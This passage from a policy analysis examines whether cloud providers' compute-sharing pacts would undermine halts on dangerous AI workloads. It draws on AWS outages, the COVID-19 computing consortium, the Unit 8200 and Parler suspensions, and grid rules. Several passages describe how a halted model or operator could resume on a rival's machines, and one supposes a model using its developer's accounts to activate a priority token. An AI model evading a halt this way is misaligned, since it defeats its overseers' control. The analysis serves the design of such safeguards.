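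The companies published the rules for these links so that any provider can adopt them. AWS's *Connection Coordinator API Specification* sets out the messages that two clouds exchange to create and manage a connection. The text, which AWS and Google maintain, covers physical lines, encryption keys, internet addresses and fault reports, but it contains no way to request a server or a chip.

The link reserves only network capacity. AWS (2026) explains in its user guide that the two companies installed lines in each region before customers asked for them. When a customer creates a connection, the providers set aside bandwidth for it. Customers cannot book bandwidth for a future emergency, and the specification's security policy rules out adding that feature. A customer could keep a connection open permanently, but would still have to find machines at the second provider if the first failed.

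The link also doesn't transfer permission. To create a connection, the customer must name its account at the destination, and the provider there must verify that an authorised user of that account supplied the activation key. A customer that Google has never accepted can't use its Amazon account to enter Google's cloud. If Amazon suspended a customer, it could presumably close its end of the connection too. The customer could then no longer use the link to move anything out, and would have to rely on what it had already copied.

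The link falls well short of a compute-sharing pact, but its specification helps show how hard it would be to send a halt notice between providers. Amazon and Google can already notify each other through software that a physical line has been disabled intentionally, and they exchange the start and end times of planned maintenance. But the status of a customer's connection is only "enabled" or "disabled", with no field for the reason. Either company can also open a fault report with the other, with a title, free text and a priority from zero to four. Engineers could probably already send a halt notice this way, though the specification would not oblige the other company to act on it.

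### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one, and Amazon advises customers to spread important systems across several. When one data centre fails, the others can usually take over. But Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that losing several data centres at once could leave too little capacity for all the work.

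In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A third strike landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

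Amazon confirmed the strikes on 2 March. It soon advised customers to "take action now to migrate those workloads to alternate AWS Regions" and to recover from backups kept elsewhere, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*. In April the disruption spread to a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. At the end of that month Amazon said repairs would take several months, as Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports.

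On 15 September Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon's safeguards could withstand. Amazon said that most customers in both countries had already moved, "using backups where available or implementing alternative solutions".

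Most of them appear to have moved to Amazon's other regions, where the company said they had restarted from backups or from data they could still reach. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Some customers probably moved to other providers under their own contracts. But neither Haranas nor Markovic mentions a rival lending Amazon machines, and it is unclear whether any offered to.

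For some customers, getting permission to move data was as much of an obstacle as finding machines. The Emirates usually require banks to keep customer data in the country. By 10 March the central bank had issued short-term certificates that let banks move some of it abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). A bank with a full backup in Frankfurt might still have had to wait for its regulator's approval before using it. Cloud providers couldn't have waived the data requirement through a compute-sharing pact.

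The strikes are the strongest argument for compute-sharing pacts. They disabled an entire region for months, and customers who had followed the usual advice to spread their systems across zones could still lose service. Amazon could absorb many of these customers because it has dozens of regions worldwide. A national provider with two data centres in one city would have had nowhere to send them. It might need a competitor's machines to keep hospitals and payment systems running, and an agreement made in peacetime would mean it didn't have to negotiate during an attack.

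Faults in a provider's software can also spread across regions. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for nearly 24 hours in 74 countries and territories. Kerravala traces the failure to a bug from July, which spread worldwide because the safeguards meant to contain regional problems also failed. Moving to another Microsoft region would not have helped, and a pact would have done little because other providers don't have Microsoft's software.

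The strikes also suggest that a useful pact would have to include providers far from the danger. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* reports that the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed the Gulf offices of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as potential targets. If Amazon had agreed with those companies to share machines only within the Gulf, one campaign could have disabled all the shared machines.

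Spare machines would also not have helped customers whose only data was in Bahrain. The providers would have had to copy that data elsewhere beforehand. A pact that promised such copying would have been the most valuable kind in March 2026, but it is also the hardest kind to reconcile with a halt.

Speed matters less after a strike on a data centre than in an ordinary outage. Amazon publicly confirmed the cause within days, and customers spent hours, weeks or months moving. Few would have noticed if a receiving provider had taken half an hour to check whether a workload was under a halt. Half an hour matters much more to a payment service during a two-hour software failure. But a service that can't tolerate that delay needs its own standby already running, because finding machines would take time even under a generous pact.

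The shortage of AI chips weakens the argument somewhat. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing and AI inference capacity is. Moving a booking system from Dubai to Frankfurt takes ordinary servers, which large providers usually have available. But a customer using several thousand AI chips in the Gulf might have found no comparable cluster free anywhere. In that case, the receiving provider would have had to take chips from someone else, so a pact would also need rules for allocating them.

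### AI developers that already use several clouds

The largest AI developers don't need a pact to move between providers. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. It also rented capacity from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Amazon now sells access to OpenAI's models. クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026) reports that Amazon announced at its annual conference, which opened on 30 November 2026, that its Bedrock service would offer GPT-6 Cyber.

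Anthropic's computing is at least as widely spread. It uses chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. In October 2025 it arranged access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, and the next month it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The three largest cloud providers all sell its Claude models. Claude stayed available when Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, and CNBC credited Anthropic's use of several providers.

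Each cloud that serves one of these models already has the weights, the chips and a contract that allows it to run the model. If Amazon alone stopped serving Claude, Anthropic could send users to Google's or Microsoft's copies, to the extent that those clouds had spare capacity. Businesses that use Claude could also switch clouds themselves by changing a setting, if they had accounts with more than one.

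A service that uses several clouds can still fail when one of them does. OpenAI was among the companies affected when Google's cloud failed in June 2025, although it had other providers. A developer may run its models on one cloud and its login system on another, and so need both. Training is also harder to move than inference. Anthropic has already adapted its software to three makers' chips, but moving a training run from Amazon's chips to Google's might still take considerable work. The chips at Google would probably be busy too, so Anthropic would have to stop some of its other work to free them.

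A halt by one cloud provider would do little more than inconvenience these companies if they opposed it. An effective halt has to go through the developer, as the American order did in June 2026, or reach every cloud that holds the weights at about the same time. A compute-sharing pact would hardly change that.

A compute-sharing pact could make much more difference to a start-up that rents 200 chips from a single provider. That is far too few to train a leading model, but plenty to run several copies of one with published weights. If the provider cut off the start-up for using the model to attack other companies, a pact with no check for halts could quickly let it resume on a competitor's machines.

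## An emergency computing pool that reviewed every job: the COVID-19 consortium

An emergency computing pool can review each job before running it instead of taking over workloads automatically. In March 2020, American companies, universities and government agencies began lending supercomputers to coronavirus researchers through the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. Its founders included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Experts reviewed each project before it received any computing time. Competing cloud providers can therefore share machines in a crisis and still check what each job is for, at least when the jobs are scientific research.

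### How the consortium began

IBM and other supercomputing organisations started discussing the idea on 11 March. The White House science office backed it on 17 March, and it launched publicly on 22 March. The organisers had no time to negotiate contracts, so members accepted a simple statement of intent instead, according to *The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (2022), an article by the consortium's leaders. Under the statement, members would provide machines and expertise free of charge, take part at their own risk without liability to one another, and not try to influence or restrict one another.

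That was enough for volunteers lending machines to scientists. But if cloud providers in a pact promised not to restrict one another, a member could cite that promise as a reason to accept a halted workload that another member had asked it to refuse.

The pool began with parts of 16 supercomputers, according to Route Fifty's *HPC resources for COVID-19 research* (2020). The supercomputers belonged to national laboratories, NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF), two universities, IBM and Amazon. Together they could perform more than 300 petaflops, or 300 million billion operations per second. Within several months the consortium had 43 members and twice that capacity, including over 50,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used to train most AI models. That is about three times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3, but the consortium's chips were older and spread over many sites,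 so they could not have worked together on one large training run.

By early 2022 the consortium had supported more than 115 projects, on subjects ranging from the structure of the virus to medical supply chains. Its leaders describe its direct effect on the pandemic as mixed. Projects involving patients did less well than basic science, partly because researchers had trouble getting patient data.

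### The path of a request

Applicants described their work in no more than two pages, according to *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a notice from MICDE, a University of Michigan institute. They submitted these descriptions through an NSF system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on research computers.

A panel of scientists then judged the proposal. The launch announcement, reproduced in Analytics India Magazine, listed the criteria as potential impact, computational feasibility, resources required and timeline. If the panel recommended the project, a committee of members that supplied machines looked for a suitable one, either the one the applicant had requested or another. Finally, the machine's owner put the applicant through its own approval process, the only stage at which anyone signed an agreement. The leaders had expected this stage to be slow,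 but it typically took a day or two because the owners' staff gave these requests priority.

The first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project started two days later. Researchers had submitted 100 proposals by 9 May, and 50 projects were active by 15 May, according to NSF slides.

Researchers had to apply and explain how their work would help against the pandemic, and each project received computing time for the purpose in its proposal. The consortium's machines did not take over jobs if a researcher's usual computer failed. Some research systems do move jobs automatically. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling of urgent HPC* (2022) describes VESTEC, which spreads urgent work such as wildfire modelling across several supercomputers and can reschedule it if one fails.

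A customer with a halted workload would have found it harder to get into the consortium than into VESTEC, but the consortium's review did not screen for halts. None of the announced criteria concerned danger. An applicant cut off by another computing centre could have omitted that fact from the two-page proposal. The scientists would probably have rejected a chatbot company seeking to serve its customers, but they might have accepted a halted model with a plausible use in drug research.

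The consortium would also have had difficulty confirming that a halted project had stayed stopped. Each project had a host that could shut it down, but the members' machines had no common accounting system. The leaders regretted this because such a system would have shown them how people were using the pool. Without one, they would have had to ask the other members one by one whether a team had started again elsewhere.

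Openness partly made up for this. The consortium had no formal agreements to protect trade secrets, so it accepted only work that researchers could publish, and outsiders could therefore learn what its machines were doing. Commercial cloud customers would not accept that condition.

### The plan for a permanent reserve

The consortium's improvised methods overworked its staff and delayed other research that depended on the same machines. In October 2021 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a blueprint for a permanent successor. The blueprint compares the reserve to the Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can support the armed forces in wartime. Government agencies, universities and companies would commit machines and experts in advance for disasters such as earthquakes, pandemics and chemical spills.

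A programme office would write the criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve in foreseeable crises, and would begin the approval process when a crisis met those criteria. A separate federal body would approve the activation policy and the rules for allocating machines. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve for a crisis that no existing plan covered. A compute-sharing pact could copy this separation, so that a provider eager to restore its customers' service would not alone decide whether an emergency existed.

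Even after activation, users would have to submit proposals and would not be guaranteed a machine. The office would keep permanent staff to handle the proposals, negotiate agreements with members in advance on matters such as payment and extra capacity, and hold at least one exercise a year. The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software platform for sharing machines another $2 million. Agencies would also have to spend about 20 percent more on computing. They could use the extra machines for their own work in normal times, but would have to give up a much larger share of their systems in an emergency.

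The blueprint leaves open whether a member could refuse a job. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, told the council that members should not be able to opt out if their machines matched an identified need. That rule makes a reserve more dependable, but a pact between cloud providers would need an exception for halted workloads. Otherwise, a provider asked to take on a halted workload could breach its contract by refusing.

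In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, tested the idea of a computing reserve in a discussion exercise about a hypothetical natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and a hypothetical eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) found that the participants had not settled how large a crisis should activate the reserve. They expected that technical problems could be solved fairly quickly with effort. Getting legal authority to share machines could take months, even in a crisis, and might require legislation or an executive order.

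Participants wanted agreements in place beforehand, but differed on whether agencies should sign them with one another or with the reserve. If each of the consortium's 43 members had signed an agreement with every other member, there would have been 903 agreements, any of which could have omitted a clause on halting jobs. With a central body, each member could have signed the same agreement, and only 43 copies would have been needed.

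The reserve still doesn't appear to exist. In early 2026, the official page of the reserve's pilot office, part of the federal computing research programme NITRD, described an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. The latest activity listed was a workshop in March 2025. NITRD's annual report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), describes 12 areas of work and doesn't mention the reserve.

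Interest in government-controlled computing has moved towards AI. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged congressional leaders to secure a dedicated supply of chips and data centres on which the government could run advanced models (Lehane, 2026). He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but did not mention the 2021 blueprint. The NSF is also making permanent a pool that gives AI researchers access to computers and data (GovExec, 2026), though it is not an emergency reserve.

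### How an urgent job gets ahead of others

An approved job still needs time on a supercomputer. Many centres keep more than 95 percent of their capacity busy by making jobs queue for hours, days or even weeks, according to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (Reuther, Arndt and colleagues, 2026). "Urgent computing" covers jobs whose results would be useless if they came late, such as a forecast of where a toxic cloud will drift. A centre can reserve time for urgent jobs it expects, but it may have to interrupt work already running to fit in an unexpected one, which engineers call pre-emption.

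In *SPRUCE*, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues describe a system in use by about 2007 on TeraGrid, a network of American research supercomputers. They modelled it on the cards that let hospital managers and fire chiefs make priority telephone calls when a disaster jams the lines. Administrators issued scientists with "right-of-way tokens", 16-character codes, before any emergency. Each token specified the machines it covered, the highest priority its holder could request, the maximum session length and when it expired.

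In an emergency, the holder entered the code on a website and named the people who could submit urgent jobs. The designers expected a session to last 4 to 24 hours. For each urgent job, the supercomputer's software checked with the website that the session was active and covered that person, machine and priority. It rejected jobs that failed this check, and the system logged every request. Administrators could revoke the tokens of people who misused them.

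The token gave only priority. Its users already needed an account on the machine, so the owner had approved them beforehand. Each centre also chose how to make room for an urgent job:

| Centre's response | Effect on running jobs | When the urgent job starts |
|---|---|---|
| Put it next in the queue | They finish normally | When enough machines are free, possibly hours or days later |
| Suspend running jobs | They wait in memory, though some may fail | Almost immediately |
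| Save checkpoints and stop running jobs | They can resume later | After saving, which can take 30 minutes or more |
| Kill running jobs | They lose unsaved work | As soon as they have stopped |

Beckman and colleagues suggested that when a centre killed a user's job, it should refund the computing time and give the user a better place in the queue. Centres could also charge less to users who agreed in advance to let urgent work interrupt their jobs. But at the time, the TeraGrid centres only put urgent jobs next in the queue, so a scientist with a highest-priority token might still have waited days.

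*The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that combining reservations with interruptible jobs worked well on a small scale. But the laboratory had no settled method for urgent work that arrived without a reservation, such as analysing a nearby supernova. It also had not decided who should get priority or when to refuse a request.

Pre-emption would also complicate a pact. If a receiving provider interrupted its own customers to make room, it would stop workloads that nobody considered dangerous, and their standby software might then look for machines elsewhere. Other providers would need to know that these workloads had been interrupted to free capacity and were not under a halt.

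### Which checks could come before an emergency

A scientist can usually wait two days for a review, but a hospital whose software for reading brain scans has failed may need it back in minutes, before a committee could meet. Even a quick queue may be too slow. Reuther and colleagues note that job scheduling usually can't support services that must respond within seconds, such as chatbots. These need software that runs permanently and adds machines as demand grows.

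Most of what the consortium did after receiving a proposal could happen months before an outage. The receiving provider could verify the hospital's identity, sign a contract, open an account and learn what the software was for. The hospital and the provider could also agree on the software's priority and which other jobs it could displace, and test it on the provider's machines. Beckman and colleagues wanted such tests at regular intervals, with a record of the last success, because nobody has time to adapt a program during a disaster.

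When the request arrives, the receiving provider has to check whether the workload is under a halt, whether it is still the software that the provider reviewed, and whether enough machines are free, because all three can change after this preparation. TeraGrid's software already checked a central website for authorization before accepting each urgent job, and a pact could add halts to an automated check of this kind. The check would be only as current as the website's list, so whoever ordered a halt would have to report it before the customer's standby software reacted.

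A central check can also fail. Beckman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could submit urgent jobs if their website went down, and they proposed backup sites. A pact would need backups too, and a rule for what to do if they all failed. If receiving providers then accepted every workload, an attacker could defeat a halt by taking down the sites, but if they refused every workload, the same attack could keep the hospital's software offline.

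Beckman and colleagues let people transfer tokens because the right person might be unreachable in an emergency. They also allowed scientists to build token activation into automated software. *The Technologies Required for Fusing HPC and Real-Time Data to Support Urgent* (2020), however, reports that a person had to use the token and choose the priority. Requiring a person slows a disaster forecast but, like human approval of a failover, it would give someone a chance to check whether a halt was in force. With automatic activation, a model that had gained access to its developer's accounts might be able to use a token itself.

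Reviewing workloads in advance would also take far more work than the consortium's reviews did. The consortium reviewed a little over 180 proposals in its first year and a half, with help from volunteer scientists. The largest clouds have millions of customers, so a pact could review only a small group in detail, such as hospitals, payment systems and the largest AI workloads. It would have to make everyone else wait for a review during the emergency or admit them with fewer checks. The start-up with 200 rented chips would probably be in that larger group.

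## Customers cut off by their cloud provider: Unit 8200 and Parler

Without a compute-sharing pact, a customer suspended by its cloud provider has to find another one itself, and some do so much faster than others. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud weeks before Microsoft disabled some of its services in September 2025. Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, was offline for five weeks after Amazon suspended it in January 2021. Other providers were not bound by either suspension, so the effect of each depended on how quickly another provider would accept the customer.

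### How Unit 8200's data left Microsoft

In late 2021 the commander of Unit 8200 met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about moving secret intelligence into Azure, Microsoft's cloud. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that the unit had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls made each day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of the same joint investigation.

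The unit therefore needed a large provider, but it didn't wait to see whether Microsoft would drop it. It appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's next article on the case.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, says the transfer began on 7 August. In a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator, it alleges that Microsoft helped by greatly raising the limits on how much data could enter or leave the unit's storage accounts at one time. Its evidence is a set of screenshots from whistleblowers. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) quotes Microsoft's reply that the customer owned the data and chose to move it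 in August, and that the move did not impede the investigation. The quoted reply doesn't mention the limits.

News reports give two figures for the amount of data, which measure different things. Leaked files suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, some of which may have belonged to other units. Several of the Guardian's sources said the archive of intercepted calls contained as much as 8,000 terabytes. If both figures are right, the calls made up at most about 70 percent of the military's data there.

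Sending 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over a week, so by keeping the quotas low, Microsoft might have kept most of the archive in place while it investigated. A quota would do much less to stop a customer from removing an AI model, whose weights might be thousands of times smaller than the archive.

Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. About a week before the public announcement on 25 September, the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service. The announcement came 50 days after the Guardian's report.

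Military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that the army's operational capabilities were undamaged, according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. The military had an obvious interest in saying so. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) noted that the unit had lost tools for large-scale data processing and analysis, and that moving to another provider would take time. The unit may therefore have kept all its recordings but temporarily lost some of its ability to search them.

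It has not been publicly confirmed which company took the data. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud, but neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the newspaper's questions. In December 2025 Microsoft said the customer had ended up storing its data with another provider, but didn't name it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that military computing units have since moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. That makes the reported plan more plausible, but it doesn't show where the calls are stored.

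### What Microsoft learned from its business records

Microsoft reached its decision without opening the unit's files, which it said was out of respect for customers' privacy. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that investigators had used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

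A provider's bills can show who pays for an account, which services the customer uses, how much it uses them and in which country. Bills alone would not distinguish an archive of intercepted calls from a film studio's recordings. Emails and project documents can reveal more about the purpose, especially if the provider's engineers helped to build the system. The leaked files suggest that Microsoft's engineers worked with the unit daily in early 2022 and understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files.

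Even so, Microsoft's first review, published in May 2025, found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. The people who knew most may not have shared what they knew. According to the Guardian, managers had told engineers not to mention Unit 8200 by name. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its promises to customers.

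The case gives some support to Heim and colleagues' argument that providers can do much of the oversight with records they already have. Microsoft found enough in its records to justify a suspension, but only after journalists had told the company what to look for, and its second review took six weeks. A provider investigating a dangerous AI model might have less time, or no outside reporting to guide its search.

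A receiving provider would have no earlier emails about the project, and its first bill would show how many chips the customer had rented but not which model was running on them. The provider that had suspended the customer could not monitor the new account either. Microsoft said in 2025 that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry does in other companies' clouds.

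### What Microsoft left running

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the ministry as a customer. Its final report of June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also continues to help protect Israel against cyberattacks. Before releasing the report, it discussed the suspension with the ministry and let the ministry submit evidence that its use of the disabled services was allowed.

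A suspension this narrow spares a customer's harmless work, but it also leaves the customer with working accounts at the same provider. Someone has to check that the forbidden work doesn't resume in those accounts, and a provider that doesn't read customers' content can check only its business records.

On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over other Israeli government data it holds, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). They say a whistleblower's documents link data at Microsoft's site in Middenmeer to an Israeli government smartphone app that Palestinians use. The regulator has not yet ruled on the complaint.

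### How Parler went offline and came back

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol, and Parler users glorified the riot. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores, and Amazon then stopped hosting the site, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts. For weeks, Amazon had complained to Parler about violent posts. It sent a final notice on 9 January and suspended the account late the next day.

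Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told users that the site might be down for up to a week while the company rebuilt it. He said Parler had prepared by avoiding services that only Amazon offered, so that its software could run on almost anyone's machines. But he later told a court that several large hosting companies had refused to take Parler, and said in a television interview that its text-message and email suppliers had also dropped it. The site took five weeks to return. If Matze's estimate was realistic, most of that delay came from other companies' refusals rather than the technical work.

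Parler first reappeared on 18 January as a single page with a statement from Matze. Users could read the page but couldn't log in or post. In *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time*, Lanxon and Thomson (2021) named the site's new host as DDoS-Guard, which the telecommunications magazine Capacity describes as Russian.

Parler sued to get back into Amazon's cloud, arguing, among other things, that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice before termination. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued, partly because the contract also let Amazon suspend an account immediately.

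The social network itself reopened on 15 February, when its web address worked for the first time since 10 January (The New York Times, 2021). The new host was SkySilk, a small cloud provider in Los Angeles. In *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*, Turton (2021) quotes SkySilk's chief executive as saying that the company does not "advocate nor condone hate" but supports a right to private judgment.

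SkySilk had suppliers of its own. Capacity describes it as a reseller of OVHcloud, a French provider, and DatacenterDynamics reports that Parler's site appeared to run in a building operated by QuadraNet. A halt notice sent only to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would not have reached SkySilk, OVHcloud or QuadraNet. If the notice had reached SkySilk's suppliers but not SkySilk, they might not have known which of its customers was Parler.

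Parler had to replace more than its servers. MakeUseOf's *Parler comes back after monthlong shutdown* reports that it registered its web address with a new company, Epik, and at first admitted only existing users. Older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021). The board had dismissed Matze, and the site returned with new rules and a promise to remove posts that incited violence, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*. Both app stores still barred Parler. Apple readmitted it in May, after it had tightened its moderation.

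### Why one customer lost five weeks and the other apparently lost little

A stopped workload needs three things to resume, and Unit 8200 and Parler differed most in one of them, permission. They also had very different amounts of time to prepare.

| | Unit 8200 | Parler |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state | Moved its archive about seven weeks before the suspension | Kept its user accounts, but reopened without older posts |
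| Capacity needed | Thousands of terabytes of storage, and tools to analyse it | Ordinary web servers for millions of users |
| Permission | Reportedly planned to use Amazon, which already served the Israeli state | Large hosts refused, and a small one accepted |
| Warning | 50 days after the Guardian's report | About a day after Amazon's final notice |
| Interruption | None that the military acknowledged | Five weeks |

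Parler stayed offline mainly because the companies with the most machines didn't want it as a customer. Capacity was not a serious obstacle, since many companies had enough ordinary servers. Saved state wasn't the obstacle either, because Amazon had promised to preserve Parler's data so that it could move, and the existing users' accounts survived. Outsiders also had copies of some of the data, because a hacker had organised a mass download of Parler's public posts as the site was going down.

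These companies had no duty to follow Amazon's decision. The suspension was in the news worldwide, so it worked rather like a halt notice that every recipient was free to ignore. Most large hosts apparently acted on it, but one small host was enough to undo the suspension. An unknown customer would probably have found a new host sooner, because providers unaware of the suspension would have had no reason to refuse.

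In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Nimbus, a large contract to supply cloud services to its ministries and military. Officials worried that the companies might cut Israel off under pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that, according to leaked documents, the contract forbids both companies from restricting Israel's access as Microsoft did. Google disputes such accounts. In Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025), a Google spokesperson says that a request for proposals is not a final contract and that the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus.

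If the leaked documents are accurate, Amazon may have had no contractual right to refuse the archive on the grounds Microsoft used. Compute-sharing pacts that made no exception for suspended customers could likewise leave providers unable to refuse many customers that another provider had cut off.

Unit 8200 also had far more warning than Parler. Israel's Justice Ministry had advised in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe could lead to orders restricting its cloud services. The Guardian's report then made a suspension likely, and Microsoft's announcement of a formal review warned the unit again. A provider has to ask questions to investigate fairly, and asking them can alert the customer. Freezing the archive on 6 August would have kept the data in place, but Microsoft would have been acting on a newspaper's allegations against a customer that its previous review had cleared. Amazon gave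 Parler too little time to arrange new hosting, and Parler complained about this in court.

The comparison is less useful for predicting what would happen to a leading AI model. An archive of phone calls mainly needs storage and a social network mainly needs web servers, so neither case shows how a shortage of AI chips would affect a customer's return to service. Neither case involved a pact, so they also don't show whether a receiving provider would ask why a customer had lost its service. Both customers were famous, and customers who quietly moved or gave up are unlikely to have left a public record.

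### Disagreement over whether the suspensions were right

Many people thought Amazon was wrong to suspend Parler. Conservatives called it censorship, and The New York Times described Parler as a test case for the openness of the internet. Amazon's defenders could point to Parler's failure to remove posts calling for violence, in the same week that people had died at the Capitol.

Critics disagreed about whether Microsoft had gone too far or not far enough. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that the decision could harm Israel's security, because the system let the army monitor conversations in which people planned attacks. The Jerusalem Post called the decision arbitrary and said Microsoft gave in quickly to pressure. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the suspension a first step and urged the company to review all its business with Israeli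 authorities. The sources inside Unit 8200 had told the Guardian that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes, and some said the unit had used them to blackmail people.

Berger argues that technology companies may have to act as a check on surveillance because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. But he warns them to be extremely cautious before cutting off a security agency that has come to depend on their machines, and he wants clear, public policies on when they may do it. Those cautions apply with more force to a rule that would bind every provider to one company's decision. If every provider had been obliged to honour Amazon's suspension, Parler could not have returned through SkySilk, and Amazon, which has its own commercial interests, would have decided whether millions of people could use the site.

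If a pact required its members to honour every suspension, any one of them could cut a customer off from all the others, whether over an unpaid bill or a dangerous model. A pact that ignored suspensions would have offered Parler a new host within hours, and would do the same for the operator of a dangerous model. Members would therefore need to treat halts of dangerous workloads differently from ordinary suspensions.

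## How grid operators help each other, and when they may refuse

A compute-sharing pact would have to define when a member must help another and when it may refuse. North American grid operators already work under binding rules on both points. The rules excuse an operator from giving help that would break the law, but they were written for failing power lines and generators, not for customers that someone had deliberately shut down.

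### Who runs the grid

North America has three major power networks, or interconnections. *Coordinate Interchange*, a draft by the energy industry standards board NAESB, lists them as Eastern, Western and ERCOT. ERCOT is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs the grid in most of that state. Within an interconnection, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines, each in its own area, and balancing authorities keep generation equal to demand. Reliability coordinators oversee groups of transmission operators and balancing authorities, and have the highest operating authority. NAESB's *Transmission Loading Relief Business Practices Draft* (2005) describes their job as assessing the grid's security and coordinating emergency operations.

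Neighbouring grid operators need one another's help because a failure in one area can spread to the next. When a line fails, its power shifts immediately to other lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Under ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2025), ERCOT and the companies that own the transmission lines in its grid try to keep transmission ties intact in an emergency. This lets them send as much help as possible to an area short of generation and makes a spreading failure less likely.

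Two years after the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A violation can cost an operator more than $1 million a day.

### The duty to help, and its conditions

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) is meant to prevent failures from spreading. Requirement R7 obliges a transmission operator to assist any other operator under the same reliability coordinator, "if requested and able".

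The request matters because a neighbour that switched lines without being asked could make the failure worse. The second condition, being able to help, protects the helper's own customers, because an operator that gave away power it needed could cause a shortage in its own area too.

The requester must also have carried out its own comparable emergency procedures. If it wants a neighbour to cut off customers to free up power, it should already have taken similar steps itself. Otherwise an operator could spare its own customers by having its neighbour's cut off instead. A cloud provider that had lost a data centre might be similarly tempted to ask a competitor for chips while keeping its own spare chips for its most profitable customers.

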